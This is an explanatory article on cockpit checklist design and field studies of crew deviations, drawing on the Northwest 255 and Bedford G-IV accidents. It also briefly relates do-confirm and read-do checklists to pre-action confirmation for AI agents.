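# Aviation checklist design, the accidents that followed missed items, and checklists for AI agents

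## What a cockpit checklist does and how it came to be studied

A normal checklist is one that an airline crew reads on every routine flight to confirm that the aircraft is ready to start its engines, taxi, take off or land. One pilot reads out the name of a control, and the other looks at it and states its position. Pilots call a few entries killer items because omitting one can by itself cause a crash. Setting the wing flaps before takeoff is the standard example.

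### Why an airliner needs flaps and slats

A wing holds an aircraft up only above a certain speed, the stall speed. Below that speed, the wing has to meet the air at so steep an angle that the air stops flowing smoothly over it and lift falls. Designers shape an airliner's wing for fast cruising, which gives it a high stall speed. They therefore add movable surfaces, called flaps on the rear edge and slats on the front edge, which extend to let the wing carry the same weight at a much lower speed.

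Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit in August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed, killing 156 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that the aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, had a stall speed of 170 knots at its weight that evening with both retracted. Slats in the takeoff position would have lowered that by 40 knots, and flaps at 11 degrees by another 6 to 8. The crew was using takeoff speeds that assumed both were extended, so the nose began to rise at 144 knots. The aircraft left the ground only at 168 knots, still just under its stall speed.

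The investigators calculated that with the flaps and slats set correctly, the aircraft would have passed 600 feet above the light pole that its wing struck. With both retracted, the calculated path was 41 feet above the ground at the same spot. With the slats extended and the flaps retracted, the calculated climb was almost the same as with the correct setting. The slats therefore accounted for most of the difference in climb on this aircraft, but one handle moves both surfaces and a single checklist item, "flaps", covers both.

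Pilots cannot feel any of this while the aircraft taxis, because the wheels carry the weight and the aircraft rolls and steers much as it would with the flaps out. Retracted flaps are not always a mistake at that stage, since some cold-weather procedures keep them up until the aircraft lines up on the runway. The MD-82 cockpit showed the flap position on an indicator low on the right side of the centre panel. Next to it were four small lights for the slats, which all stay dark when the slats are retracted, so pilots have to notice that a blue light is missing. NTSB investigators noted that all these cues were outside or at the edge of the area that pilots normally watch during the takeoff run. The aircraft did not seem sluggish either, because it gathered speed at the predicted rate until the nose came up.

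Airliners also have a takeoff configuration warning, an alarm that sounds if the crew applies takeoff power with a critical control set wrongly. It is designed to stay silent during taxi, and at Detroit it had no electrical power. Before reaching the runway, the crew has to look at the flaps to find out that they are up, and the checklist sets a time for doing so.

### Two pilots, a flow and a list

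Modern airliners have two pilots, a captain and a first officer. On each flight, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who reads the checklists, handles the radio and cross-checks. They usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain stays in command. At the airlines that Dismukes and Berman (2010) studied in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, the captain also always steers the aircraft on the ground. Older airliners had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and read out much of the checklist.

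Pilots normally begin with a flow, a practised sequence of settings and checks that they carry out from memory. The pilot monitoring then reads the checklist, which repeats the most important items. This format is called do-confirm. Dismukes and Berman describe a flow for the descent in which the pilot monitoring, among other things, switches on the seat belt sign, checks the cabin pressurization and scans the flight instruments for failure flags. The checklist that follows repeats the first two items but not the instrument scan. In the alternative format, read-do, the pilot reads each item and then carries it out.

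The normal checklist is divided into task-checklists, one for each phase, from Before Start, Taxi and Before Takeoff through to landing and shutdown. At most airlines, one pilot calls for each task-checklist by name, and one of the pilots announces when it is complete. The task-checklists are concentrated before the phases in which a wrong setting leaves the least time to recover. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) cites figures from 1988 showing that takeoff, approach and landing took up 27 percent of an average flight but accounted for 76.3 percent of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft.

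The most obvious purpose of a checklist is to spare the crew from relying on memory, and US regulations require every airline to provide a check procedure that does this. Degani and Wiener add that a checklist makes two people check each other's work, settles which of them does what, and gives airline managers and regulators some control over how crews prepare an aircraft. These purposes can conflict. For example, a manager who wants proof that every switch was set will want a longer list than a pilot who wants to be sure the flaps are set.

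Checklists for failures and emergencies look similar to normal checklists and serve some of the same purposes, but pilots use them in very different circumstances. Most airlines print the normal checklist on a simple card and keep the emergency checklists in a handbook or manual. Emergency checklists are mostly read-do, which suits actions that crews seldom practise. Pilots rarely need one on a passenger flight, and when they do, they know that a slip could turn a fault into an accident. A short-haul pilot goes through the normal checklists three to ten times a day and nearly always finds everything set correctly. Degani and Wiener compare the effect to that of a car's seat belt, since drivers know what the belt is for but almost never see it do anything.

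Northwest's handbook for the MD-82, as the NTSB report sets it out, shows how much a single item can involve. "Flaps" was the first item on the Taxi checklist. The first officer was allowed to extend the flaps as part of the flow once the aircraft had cleared the parking area, so by the time of the check they would normally be out already. The check then ran as follows:

1. The first officer reads out "flaps" and looks at the flap handle. If it is not at the planned takeoff setting, the first officer moves it there.
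2. The first officer confirms that the handle is in the right position, that the flap indicator agrees with it, and that the blue slat light is on.
3. The first officer calls out the setting, for example "flaps 11".
4. The captain looks at the indicator, compares it with the first officer's call, and answers with the setting it shows: "flaps 11".

The handle shows the flap position the crew has commanded, and the pointers on the indicator show where the flaps actually are. By doing all four steps, the crew compares the command with the result, and two people read the indicator separately. Most items require less. On the Landing checklist, for example, the pilot monitoring reads "landing gear", and the pilot flying checks and answers "down, three green", meaning that each of the three sets of wheels has a green light showing it is locked in place. The pilot monitoring then looks as well. This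 spoken procedure is called challenge and response.

### How the research began

Investigators had asked for a review of checklists long before Detroit. On 26 December 1968, a Pan American Boeing 707 carrying cargo and mail crashed on takeoff from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska, killing its crew of three. The first officer had apparently lowered the flaps while the crew read the Taxi checklist, and the captain had raised them again, apparently to follow the airline's cold-weather procedure. When the first officer learned of this, he said, "let's not forget them". The crew did forget, and no later checklist item could have reminded them. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1969) found that flaps appeared only in the taxi part of the checklist, not in the part for the minutes just before takeoff. The warning horn did not sound because, in the cold air, the engines reached takeoff power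 before the throttles had moved far enough to trigger it.

In May 1969 the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, have airline checklists reviewed to ensure that each one reminded the crew, immediately before takeoff, of every item critical to safe flight. The FAA first pointed to its earlier notices telling crews to double-check the flaps in cold weather. The NTSB replied that it had meant every takeoff, whatever the weather, and resubmitted the recommendation. The FAA then said it was preparing instructions for its inspectors.

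Those instructions did not prevent the problem from recurring. In December 1986, with FAA approval, the airline operating the MD-82s that Northwest had just acquired removed "flaps" from the Before Takeoff checklist and left it only on the Taxi checklist, the same arrangement that investigators had criticized in 1969. Eight months later, the crew in the Detroit crash did not carry out the Taxi checklist.

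At the public hearing on the Detroit accident, the NTSB called Earl Wiener, a University of Miami professor who studied cockpit automation. He testified that he knew of no human factors research (research on how equipment suits the people who use it) on checklist design. He had looked in his own library and found a couple of engineering handbooks that advised little more than visible type and a card that was easy to handle. The NTSB then asked the FAA to convene a research group to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist improved crews' performance, and to recommend standards for checklist typography.

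The wording of that request shows that people still saw the problem narrowly. Wiener and Asaf Degani, of the San Jose State University Foundation, began their own study for NASA the same way, treating the paper card as a display to be made more readable. They came to regard readability as the "outer shell" of the problem, and concluded that the core lay in the design concepts behind the checklists and the social reasons that led some pilots to misuse them or not read them.

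### The 1990 and 2010 field studies

Most of what researchers know about checklists in daily airline use comes from two studies in which an observer sat behind the pilots. For their 1990 report, Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, at one US airline that used Boeing 737s and 757s. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven large US airlines, and searched three collections of accident and incident reports, including NASA's voluntary reports from pilots and controllers.

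Degani and Wiener did not tell the crews what they were looking for and took no notes in the cockpit, as they explain in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), the journal version of the study. Both choices made pilots more likely to behave as usual, but the record then depended on the observers' memory. Degani and Wiener also decided against a statistical analysis of the incident reports, because most reports described how an event ended and not which checklist error had led to it, and because people who volunteer a report are not a fair sample of those who make mistakes. The 1990 study is therefore good evidence that pilots do certain things, such as reciting a list from memory with the card still in its slot, but not of how often they do them.

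Twenty years later, Key Dismukes of NASA and Ben Berman, an airline pilot working with San Jose State University, counted how often crews departed from written procedures. Berman observed 60 flights at three airlines, only two of them at one airline, in six types of aircraft. He took notes in flight and wrote them up afterwards, recording every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however slight. He recorded 899, of which 194 were in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in the primary tasks of operating the aircraft. Dismukes and Berman call these "deviations" and rarely "errors", because some were sensible and others were hard to avoid.

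Berman saw an average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, but the number varied widely. Thirty-one flights had two or fewer, and the other 29 had between three and 13. Crews that deviated often before takeoff also tended to do so afterwards (a correlation of 0.54 for checklist deviations), which suggests that some of the variation came from the crews' habits and not just from that day's conditions.

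A figure of 3.2 deviations per flight is small relative to the number of chances a crew has to deviate. One of the airlines had ten checklists with a total of 197 challenge and response items, so 3.2 deviations is about 1.6 percent per item. But a pilot can go wrong on each item in several ways, such as not answering, using the wrong words or not looking, and each of these is a separate opportunity to deviate. Dismukes and Berman therefore put the rate per opportunity at probably well under one percent, which they consider ordinary for skilled human work. This is a rough estimate based on one airline's checklists.

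Someone noticed and corrected ("trapped") only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations. On the 31 flights whose outcomes were traced, 460 of the 518 deviations of all kinds had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to put right, such as a wrong speed or a system set incorrectly. The low rate of harm is probably due as much to the other layers of protection as to the checklists.

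The counts have limits, which the authors acknowledge. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second person would have recorded the same things. Berman used the direction of a pilot's head to judge whether the pilot had looked at a control, but eyes can move without the head. The crews knew he was observing them and had given permission, so they may have been more careful than usual. Neither study compared two checklist designs under controlled conditions, so their design advice rests on watching what goes wrong and reasoning about why.

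A similar design problem now arises with AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using software tools to take actions, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking. The program around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools and carries out the actions the model proposes. Before carrying out an action, the scaffold can require a person, a program or a model to confirm a set of conditions, called a pre-action checklist. Pilots miss items because of habit, hurry and interruption, and those weaknesses shaped the design of cockpit checklists. Whether each of the resulting rules also suits agents depends on how agents fail.

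## Checklists that are never started: Northwest 255 and habitual skipping

A checklist lists the items pilots would otherwise have to remember, but one of them still has to remember to start it. Northwest required the captain to call for each task-checklist by name while on the ground, and required the first officer to ask about it if the call was late.

These rules specified who started a checklist, but not exactly when. Most checklists have an obvious cue, as the NTSB explained in its analysis of the Detroit crash. The final closing of the cabin door prompts the Before Start checklist, the start of the last engine prompts After Start, and the stop line at the edge of the runway prompts Before Takeoff. No such event prompts the Taxi checklist, which a crew could reasonably run at any point on the way to the runway. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished it within a minute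 or two of starting to taxi, so in practice habit determined the timing. During that time they also had to contact the ground controller, write down a route and find their place among the other aircraft.

### The taxi out at Detroit

Flight 255 was running late on the evening of 16 August 1987, and a storm was approaching Detroit. The flight was due to continue to Phoenix and then to Santa Ana, California, where the crew faced a night curfew. Almost half an hour before takeoff, both pilots were saying they would not reach Santa Ana that night. At 20:28 the controllers finished reversing the direction of traffic at the airport because the wind was shifting. The crew had based their takeoff calculations on runway 21 left or 21 right, neither of which was now in use for departures.

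The first officer had by then taken over part of the captain's job. He had signed the flight release, which regulations require the captain to sign. At 20:29 he began the Before Start checklist without being asked, and the captain said "lets do the checklist" eight seconds later. At the end of the list, the first officer read out three of the captain's switches together, answered for him that they were all on, and declared the checklist complete. The captain answered "on, on, on" three seconds later. Once the engines were running, the first officer went through the After Start checklist, again without being asked, and did not announce that it was complete.

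The next few minutes went as follows, according to the NTSB's account and its transcript of the cockpit recording:

- **20:34:50.** The ground controller cleared the flight to taxi, told the crew to expect runway 3 centre, and asked if they had the latest recorded bulletin on weather and runways. The first officer said they had, but they had not yet received it.
- **20:35:43.** The controller told them to turn off at taxiway C and to change radio frequency. The first officer repeated the route but not the frequency, and did not change it.
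- **20:35:55.** The first officer told the captain that he was leaving their shared radio channel to get the new bulletin. At about this point in a normal taxi he would have lowered the flaps. The captain began talking to a flight attendant about the passenger count and the spare crew seats.
- **20:36:37.** One of the people in the cockpit said that the takeoff speeds were okay, and three seconds later the captain said "trim setting". Both are items on the Taxi checklist, but nobody replied to either remark. Nobody had read out "flaps", the first item.
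- **20:37:08.** The captain asked whether they could use runway 3 centre, the shortest of the three available. The first officer looked it up in the performance manual. At 90°F the limit was 145,100 pounds, and the aircraft weighed 144,047.
- **20:38:01.** The first officer told the controller that they had gone past taxiway C. The captain had missed the turn and explained that he had been thinking of runway 21. The controller gave them another route and repeated the new frequency.

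After the pilots changed frequency, a second controller revised the route again and warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The pilots checked the weight limit again. Then the pace slowed, and from 20:41 they spent most of a minute discussing who had built a commuter aircraft they could see. At 20:42:11 the tower sent them onto the runway to wait. They were there for nearly two minutes, during which the first officer went through the last three items of the Before Takeoff checklist, which had also included "flaps" until eight months earlier.

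Another sign of trouble appeared after the takeoff run began, when the crew could not engage the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. The captain realized that they had not set the thrust computer to its takeoff mode, another item on the Taxi checklist, and they corrected this before the aircraft reached 100 knots. Neither pilot asked what else they might have missed, and by then they had little time to think about it. The first officer called "rotate", the cue to raise the nose, 12 seconds after he called 100 knots.

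### What the investigators knew and what they inferred

The flight recorder showed that the flap handle stayed in the retracted position from when the aircraft left the gate until it crashed. Damage to the handle, the flap tracks and the slat cables was consistent with this. The NTSB accepted that evidence over the recollections of two other Northwest pilots, who had seen the aircraft at the airport in the twilight and thought its flaps were extended. The voice recording shows that the captain did not call for the Taxi checklist, the first officer did not ask about it, and neither pilot called out a flap setting.

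The NTSB wrote that it "could not determine conclusively" why the first officer did not lower the flaps. The bulletin and the performance manual may have distracted him when he would normally have done it, or he may have put it off in case the new runway required a different setting. Either way, he always lowered the flaps early in the taxi, so once the aircraft was well past that point he could easily have believed that he had done so. The captain could have made the same assumption, because the first officer did not have to tell him when he moved the flap handle.

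The NTSB explained the missed checklist in a similar way. The wrong turn and the radio calls about it occupied the crew for almost two minutes. By then the aircraft was no longer where they normally ran the Taxi checklist, and nothing they saw outside reminded them to run it. They would usually have finished the list by that stage, and the NTSB believed that the pilots thought they had. They had done some of the work by setting the trim and the takeoff speeds and entering the planned flap setting into a cockpit computer. That could have made the mistake easier to make, although the NTSB did not say so.

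This explanation fits the recording well, but neither pilot survived to confirm it. The NTSB thought the remarks about speeds and trim could mean that the crew were preparing to start the checklist, or that they were updating one they believed they had already done.

The investigators were more confident about the effect of the reversed roles. Under Northwest's rules, a crew would miss a checklist only if both pilots forgot it. When the first officer started every list himself and the captain waited for him to do it, the crew depended on the first officer's memory, which failed when he was busiest. Colleagues said this captain would not tolerate departures from procedure, and he had worked as a check airman, a senior pilot who examines others. The NTSB reasoned that two well-regarded pilots would not have been so comfortable working this way unless they had seen other crews do the same. It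 had no direct evidence of how common the practice was.

### How often crews forget to start a checklist

Dismukes and Berman recorded 13 failures to call for a checklist on the 60 flights they observed. As a rough estimate, the pilots failed to call for about 2 percent of checklists, assuming the ten per flight used at one of the airlines was typical.

The other pilot caught ten of the 13 missed checklists, whereas crews caught only 14 percent of checklist deviations in general. A missing checklist is probably easier to notice than a careless answer to one item, because the second pilot also expects the list and has a part in it. The result supports rules like Northwest's, which require one pilot to speak up when the other forgets. It also suggests that the Detroit crew lost considerable protection when the captain stopped helping to start the lists.

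Bad timing was more common. Dismukes and Berman counted 31 checklists that crews started at a poor moment. A pilot who starts a checklist late or in the middle of other work has less attention to give it and less time to correct any problems it reveals.

### Does schedule pressure cause skipping?

Degani and Wiener warned in their 1990 report that production pressure, the need to keep to schedule, can lead pilots to treat the checklist as less important or to leave it out. The Northwest 255 crew had reasons to hurry at Detroit, with a late flight, a curfew and an approaching storm. The NTSB included the delay and the curfew among the possible distractions, but it considered none of the evening's events extraordinary for such an experienced crew.

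The Detroit recording does not suggest that the pilots skipped the Taxi checklist to save time. They had time to talk about the commuter aircraft, and they then sat on the runway for nearly two minutes. If hurry played a part, it probably did so earlier, by giving them more to think about while the first officer was listening to the bulletin and checking the runway limits. A crew that forgets a checklist because it is busy needs a better reminder. Deliberately skipping one to depart earlier is a different problem.

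Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations on late flights. They noted that lateness did appear to matter in an NTSB study of accidents attributed to crew error. Both findings could be correct. Lateness might do little harm on an ordinary day and become dangerous only in combination with other problems. A flight may also be late because something has already gone wrong, and that problem could be what distracts the crew.

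The 2010 comparison cannot rule out an effect of schedule pressure, because it covers only 60 flights and counts deviations of every kind, while failures to start a checklist were rare. Still, the case for schedule pressure is based largely on accidents and on incidents that pilots chose to report, and the only count of routine flights does not support it.

In that study, crews on their first flight or first day together did make substantially more deviations. The two pilots at Detroit, however, had flown 18 flights together on six days that month. Pilots who are new to each other may make more slips because they have not yet learned to coordinate, but familiar pilots can settle into a shortcut that neither questions. An accident in 2014 involved an extreme case of this.

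### Bedford and the check that pilots stopped making

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. The crew had tried to take off with the gust lock on. The lock holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still while an aircraft is parked, so that the wind cannot damage them. The elevators raise and lower the nose, and with them locked, the pilots could not lift the aircraft off the runway.

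The Starting Engines checklist included releasing the lock. As a second safeguard, the next checklist included moving all the flight controls as far as they will go in each direction to confirm that they are free. The crew did neither. The cockpit recorder captured no mention of a checklist in the roughly 11 minutes from when the passengers boarded until the aircraft reached the runway, although the manufacturer's manual had five to complete before takeoff.

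A data recorder on the aircraft recorded 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots over nine months, including the last. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots made a complete control check before only two of those takeoffs. Before another 16, they fully moved one or two of the three types of control surface. The NTSB concluded that they had omitted the complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs, and called this "intentional, habitual noncompliance".

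The pilots undoubtedly had a habit of skipping the check, but we can only infer that they skipped it intentionally. They may once have decided that it was unnecessary and later stopped thinking about it at all. Testimony from another pilot suggests that their standards had slipped. He had flown with the junior of the two several years earlier, and said that the junior pilot made a complete control check before each of their flights, though even then without reading through a formal checklist.

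Several features of the operation made it unlikely that anyone would correct them. The owner had one aircraft and two pilots, who for years had almost always flown with each other. A substitute had last flown more than a year before the accident. An outside auditor had approved the operator's safety management in 2012, but did not watch the pilots fly because they had no flights scheduled during the audit. The controls had moved normally on all of the previous 175 takeoffs, so skipping the check had never caused the pilots any trouble.

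Hurry does not explain the practice either, since the crew followed it on almost every flight. On the day of the crash they had been at Bedford for nearly six hours, waiting for their passengers to return from an event.

The NTSB found no data on how often other business-jet crews omitted the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a US trade group, to find out. The NBAA's resulting report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), used flight data from 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. Its definition of a complete check was almost the same as the NTSB's, but it also included the spoilers, panels on top of the wing, on aircraft whose manufacturers required pilots to check them.

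| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, 176 takeoffs | Business jets, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82.3% |
| Partial | 9% | 15.6% |
| None | 90% | 2.0% |

The Bedford crew was far from typical. Flights with no check at all were about 45 times as common on their aircraft as in the larger sample. But one flight in six in that sample took off without a complete check, which is a high rate for an easy test of controls the aircraft cannot fly without.

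Some of the partial checks may have been less careless than they look. The analysts allowed for sensor errors, but would still have counted a pilot who moved a control almost to its limit as not checking it. The NBAA also noted that manufacturers describe the check in different ways. However, only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators had a flight data monitoring programme at the time. Operators that choose to monitor their pilots probably care more about procedures than others do, so the true rate across business aviation could be higher. The data also show only how the controls moved, not whether the crew read a checklist.

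News of the accident had a limited effect. Before it, crews made no check on an average of 2.8 percent of flights. After the crash and the preliminary report two weeks later, the average fell to 1.47 percent, but by the end of 2015 it had risen back to about 2 percent. Neither the rate of partial checks nor the total rate of incomplete checks changed much. The total was 17.66 percent from January 2013 until the final report came out in September 2015, and 17.58 percent in the three months that followed.

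Crews have also missed control locks on aircraft other than business jets. In a later safety alert, the NTSB counted four accidents within two years in which pilots tried to fly with the locks in place. It linked such omissions to interruptions, time pressure and divided attention as well as to complacency.

### When to run the list

The Detroit crash suggests tying each checklist to an event that the crew cannot miss. "During taxi" is a poor cue because it covers many minutes, and a busy crew can keep putting the list off. An airline could instead have the crew run the list before the aircraft first moves under its own power, or stop at a fixed point until they have finished it. Both would take some time, and neither would suit every airport. Flaps, for example, may have to stay up until the aircraft is clear of obstacles in the parking area, as Northwest's procedures recognized.

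Degani and Wiener also recommend finishing important lists such as the Taxi checklist as early as possible on the ground. Otherwise the crew may still be reading when a controller clears them onto the runway. But a new runway or a change in the weather can make a setting wrong after the crew has checked it. Repeating the most critical items just before takeoff, as the NTSB had recommended in 1969, guards against this. The first officer at Detroit went through the Before Takeoff items while the aircraft stood on the runway. If "flaps" had still been among them, he would probably have looked at the handle with about a minute to spare.

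They also advise leaving some slack between the checklist and the tasks around it, so that a crew that falls behind can catch up and correct what it finds. The Bedford accident shows why. The crew reached the runway about nine minutes after starting the engines. A control check at any point during that time would have revealed the lock while the aircraft was stationary or moving slowly. Instead, the pilot flying discovered it at about 129 knots, when he tried to raise the nose. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could have stopped on the pavement if the crew had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds. They began braking after ten seconds but did not reduce engine power until four seconds later.

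These timing rules help only against forgetting. A better cue might have reminded the Detroit crew of a checklist they meant to run, but the Bedford pilots had an unmistakable cue in every engine start and ignored it for months. To correct such habits, the NBAA proposed regular monitoring of flight data. The data were already on board the Bedford aircraft, and monitoring them would have exposed the missing checks long before the accident.

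## Using the list to direct the work or to confirm it

A checklist's value depends on what the pilots have done before they start it. A do-confirm crew has already set the controls and uses the list to check them, while a read-do crew uses the list to set them. The wording of the list can be the same for both.

Take a simplified takeoff checklist with five items: flaps, trim, takeoff speeds, flight controls and pitot heat. (Trim is an adjustment at the tail that balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down, and pitot heat keeps ice out of the probes that measure airspeed.) A do-confirm crew would use it like this:

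1. The pilots carry out their flow. From memory, they set the flaps and trim, enter the takeoff speeds, move the flight controls to their limits and switch on the pitot heat.
2. One pilot calls for the checklist, and the pilot monitoring reads out "flaps".
3. Both pilots look at the flap setting, and the other pilot states it.
4. They do the same for trim, takeoff speeds, flight controls and pitot heat, and change something only if they find a mistake.
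5. The pilot monitoring announces that the checklist is complete.

For a read-do crew, the flaps are still up when the reading begins:

1. One pilot calls for the checklist, and the pilot monitoring reads out "flaps".
2. The other pilot moves the flap handle to the takeoff setting and announces it.
3. The pilot monitoring reads out "trim", and the other pilot sets and announces that. They continue in the same way through takeoff speeds, flight controls and pitot heat.
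4. The pilot monitoring announces that the checklist is complete.

Both crews finish with five spoken answers. But the do-confirm crew has attended to each control twice, and the read-do crew only once.

### One name for two opposite formats

Writers on checklists use conflicting names for these formats. In their 1990 report, Degani and Wiener called do-confirm "challenge-response" and read-do a "do-list". *Checklist Discipline*, a 2018 article in the business-pilot magazine BCA, uses "challenge/response" for read-do, which the FAA calls "challenge-do-verify". "Challenge-response" can also mean just the spoken exchange between the pilots, which both formats use. The terms do-confirm and read-do appear in Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto*, according to the summary in Shortform's *Budgeting and Planning*.

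| Source | Set first, then check | Read, then set |
|---|---|---|
| Degani and Wiener, 1990 | challenge-response | do-list |
| Dismukes and Berman | flow-check | read-do |
| FAA terms, in BCA | do-verify | challenge-do-verify |
| Pilots' terms, in BCA | the flow | challenge/response |
| Gawande, in Shortform | do-confirm | read-do |

### Two kinds of backup

Degani and Wiener explain the difference between the formats in terms of redundancy, meaning a second safeguard in case the first fails. A checklist can provide what they call configuration redundancy, in which the list backs up the initial setting of the controls, and mutual redundancy, in which the pilots back each other up as they go through the list.

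Do-confirm with two pilots provides both configuration redundancy and mutual redundancy. Read-do removes configuration redundancy, because there is no earlier setting for the list to back up. It can keep mutual redundancy if the pilot who reads the item also watches what the other pilot does.

Airlines sometimes give up mutual redundancy by leaving a checklist to one pilot. When two-pilot cockpits replaced those with a flight engineer, several airlines allowed the pilot who was not flying to both read out and answer the items during some phases of flight. *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) describes an airline that wanted its captains at the cockpit door in time to say goodbye to the first-class passengers, so the first officer had to do most of the checklist for securing the parked aircraft alone.

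| | Two pilots take part | One pilot works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Do-confirm** | The list backs up the setting, and the pilots back each other up | The list backs up the setting |
| **Read-do** | The pilots back each other up | No backup |

A Republic Airlines flight in 1983 had no backup of either kind. The airline's Climb checklist for the DC-9-82 included switching on the centre fuel tank pumps, and one pilot, the pilot monitoring, both read and answered it. Just after takeoff a knob came off the autopilot panel and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the checklist earlier than usual. The first officer started the items, planning to pause partway until the captain wanted the flaps and slats retracted. The captain's command to retract them and a radio call then interrupted him. He later wrote that he might have left the centre pumps off.

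Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The main tank in each wing was empty, but the centre tank held all the fuel the flight needed. During the descent the crew went through the emergency checklist and switched on every fuel pump, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

### What a second look is worth

Some invented numbers show what the flow and the check can achieve together. Suppose that the flow misses the flaps once in 100 flights, and that the check misses such an omission once in 10. Over 1,000 flights, the flow leaves the flaps up ten times and the check catches nine of those. One aircraft reaches the runway with its flaps up:

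1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now suppose the pilots skip the flow and set the flaps when they reach that item on the list. If they miss it as often as they would have in the flow, the rate returns to 1 in 100. That is ten times as high, even though the crew still runs a checklist on every flight.

A printed prompt might make read-do more reliable than a flow from memory. Degani and Wiener cite Swain and Guttman, who studied human error in nuclear power plants and estimated an error rate of 1 in 100 per item for a checklist with no way to tick items off, and 3 in 1,000 for one with it. An ordinary cockpit card has no way to tick items off. Even at the lower rate, a single read-do pass would miss the flaps three times as often as the flow and check together in the example.

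The assumption that a check misses only one omission in ten may be optimistic. On the flights that Dismukes and Berman studied, crews set up an aircraft system incorrectly 62 times, and someone caught the mistake in 32 cases. Only some of the wrong settings involved items on a checklist, so these figures don't measure checklists alone. But if a check caught only half of the flow's omissions, the combined rate in the example would be 1 in 200.

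The multiplication also works only if the "1 in 10" is the crew's chance of missing the error on flights where the flow went wrong. If an airline estimated that chance in a simulator by moving switches at random and counting how often crews noticed, the result would probably be too favourable, because on a real flight the same habit or expectation can produce the error and then hide it. Suppose that three of the ten omissions in the example have a cause that also always defeats the check. All three get through, along with an average of 0.7 from the other seven, so the rate is 3.7 per 1,000 flights instead of one.

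One pilot's report to NASA, which Degani and Wiener quote, describes such a case. On a 95-degree day, both pilots acknowledged that their heavy aircraft could take off only with the flaps at 5, not at the usual 1. Out of habit, they then both set the speeds for flaps 1, selected flaps 1, and confirmed flaps 1 on the takeoff checklist. The flow, the list and the presence of a second pilot all failed to prevent the mistake. One of them realized it halfway down the runway and moved the handle.

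*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a similar failure at an airline with a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s. On a few of the aircraft, the first officer had to switch the pressurization system to flight mode after engine start. On one flight the first officer didn't, perhaps out of habit from flying the more common type. Two later checklists covered that panel, and the pilots missed the setting both times.

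The same kind of oversight contributed to the crash of a Helios Airways 737 in August 2005. The pressurization mode switch was set to manual, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedures and again on the Before Start and After Takeoff checklists. They later misunderstood the warnings and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Pilots nearly always find that switch in its normal position, and expecting to see it there could have affected all three checks.

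A check by someone else should help, since people find it hard to notice their own mistakes. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses checking medication in a simulated case detected more errors than a single nurse did. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a review for hospitals, adds that double checks work best when the two people work independently. Pilots cannot check each other fully independently, because they share a plan and have just watched each other prepare the aircraft.

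### Why crews skip the flow

The most common checklist deviation that Dismukes and Berman recorded, with 48 of the 194 cases, was running a flow-then-check procedure as read-do. In these cases one or both pilots skipped some or all of the flow and set most of the controls while reading the list.

Someone corrected only one of the 48, which is not surprising because the result looks normal. A pilot reads every item, someone answers it, and the control is in the right position by the end, even though the crew has lost a safeguard.

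Pilots who skip the flow also leave some tasks undone, because the checklist repeats only the more important items. In the descent procedure described earlier, a pilot who went straight to the list would never scan the flight instruments for failure flags. A shorter checklist may give pilots less reason to merge it with the flow, but those who still do will miss more tasks.

Dismukes and Berman suspected that both the procedures and the pilots were at fault. At the airline with that descent procedure, crews ran it as read-do in most of the cases Berman observed. When most crews depart from a procedure in the same way, the procedure probably doesn't fit the conditions they work in. Another checklist repeated almost everything in the flow before it, so pilots may have found it simpler to do the work once, from the card. Time pressure may also have contributed.

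Berman and Dismukes add that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time. The second check usually finds nothing, and a busy pilot can easily see it as a waste of attention. They advise airlines to explain to pilots why they must check things twice, remove excessive repetition, and define which items need a second look and which ones a pilot may answer from the memory of having just set them.

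Degani and Wiener had already seen crews with long checklists flip simple switches as they read them out, including those for the lights, pitot heat and transponder (the radio device that identifies an aircraft to controllers). They warned that the habit could easily spread from minor switches to critical ones.

An airline that finds its crews doing this could also accept read-do for that phase and print every item from the flow on the card. Crews would no longer skip the previously unlisted tasks, but they would still lose the second look. For killer items such as the flaps, the airline would do better to fix the procedure and keep the second look.

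Do-confirm can work well when crews follow it. On one of the 60 flights, the captain forgot to tune his navigation radio for the landing approach, which he should have done before briefing the first officer. The crew found and corrected the mistake when they reached the "navigation radios" item on the Approach checklist.

### When reading first makes sense

Emergency checklists are mostly read-do because a flow depends on practice. Boorman (2001) wrote in a paper on Boeing's electronic checklist that most checklists for failures guide pilots through steps they have not memorized. FAA guidance quoted in *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals* (2023), a brief from the aviation safety consultancy PRISM, likewise assigns do-verify to normal checklists and challenge-do-verify to abnormal and emergency ones.

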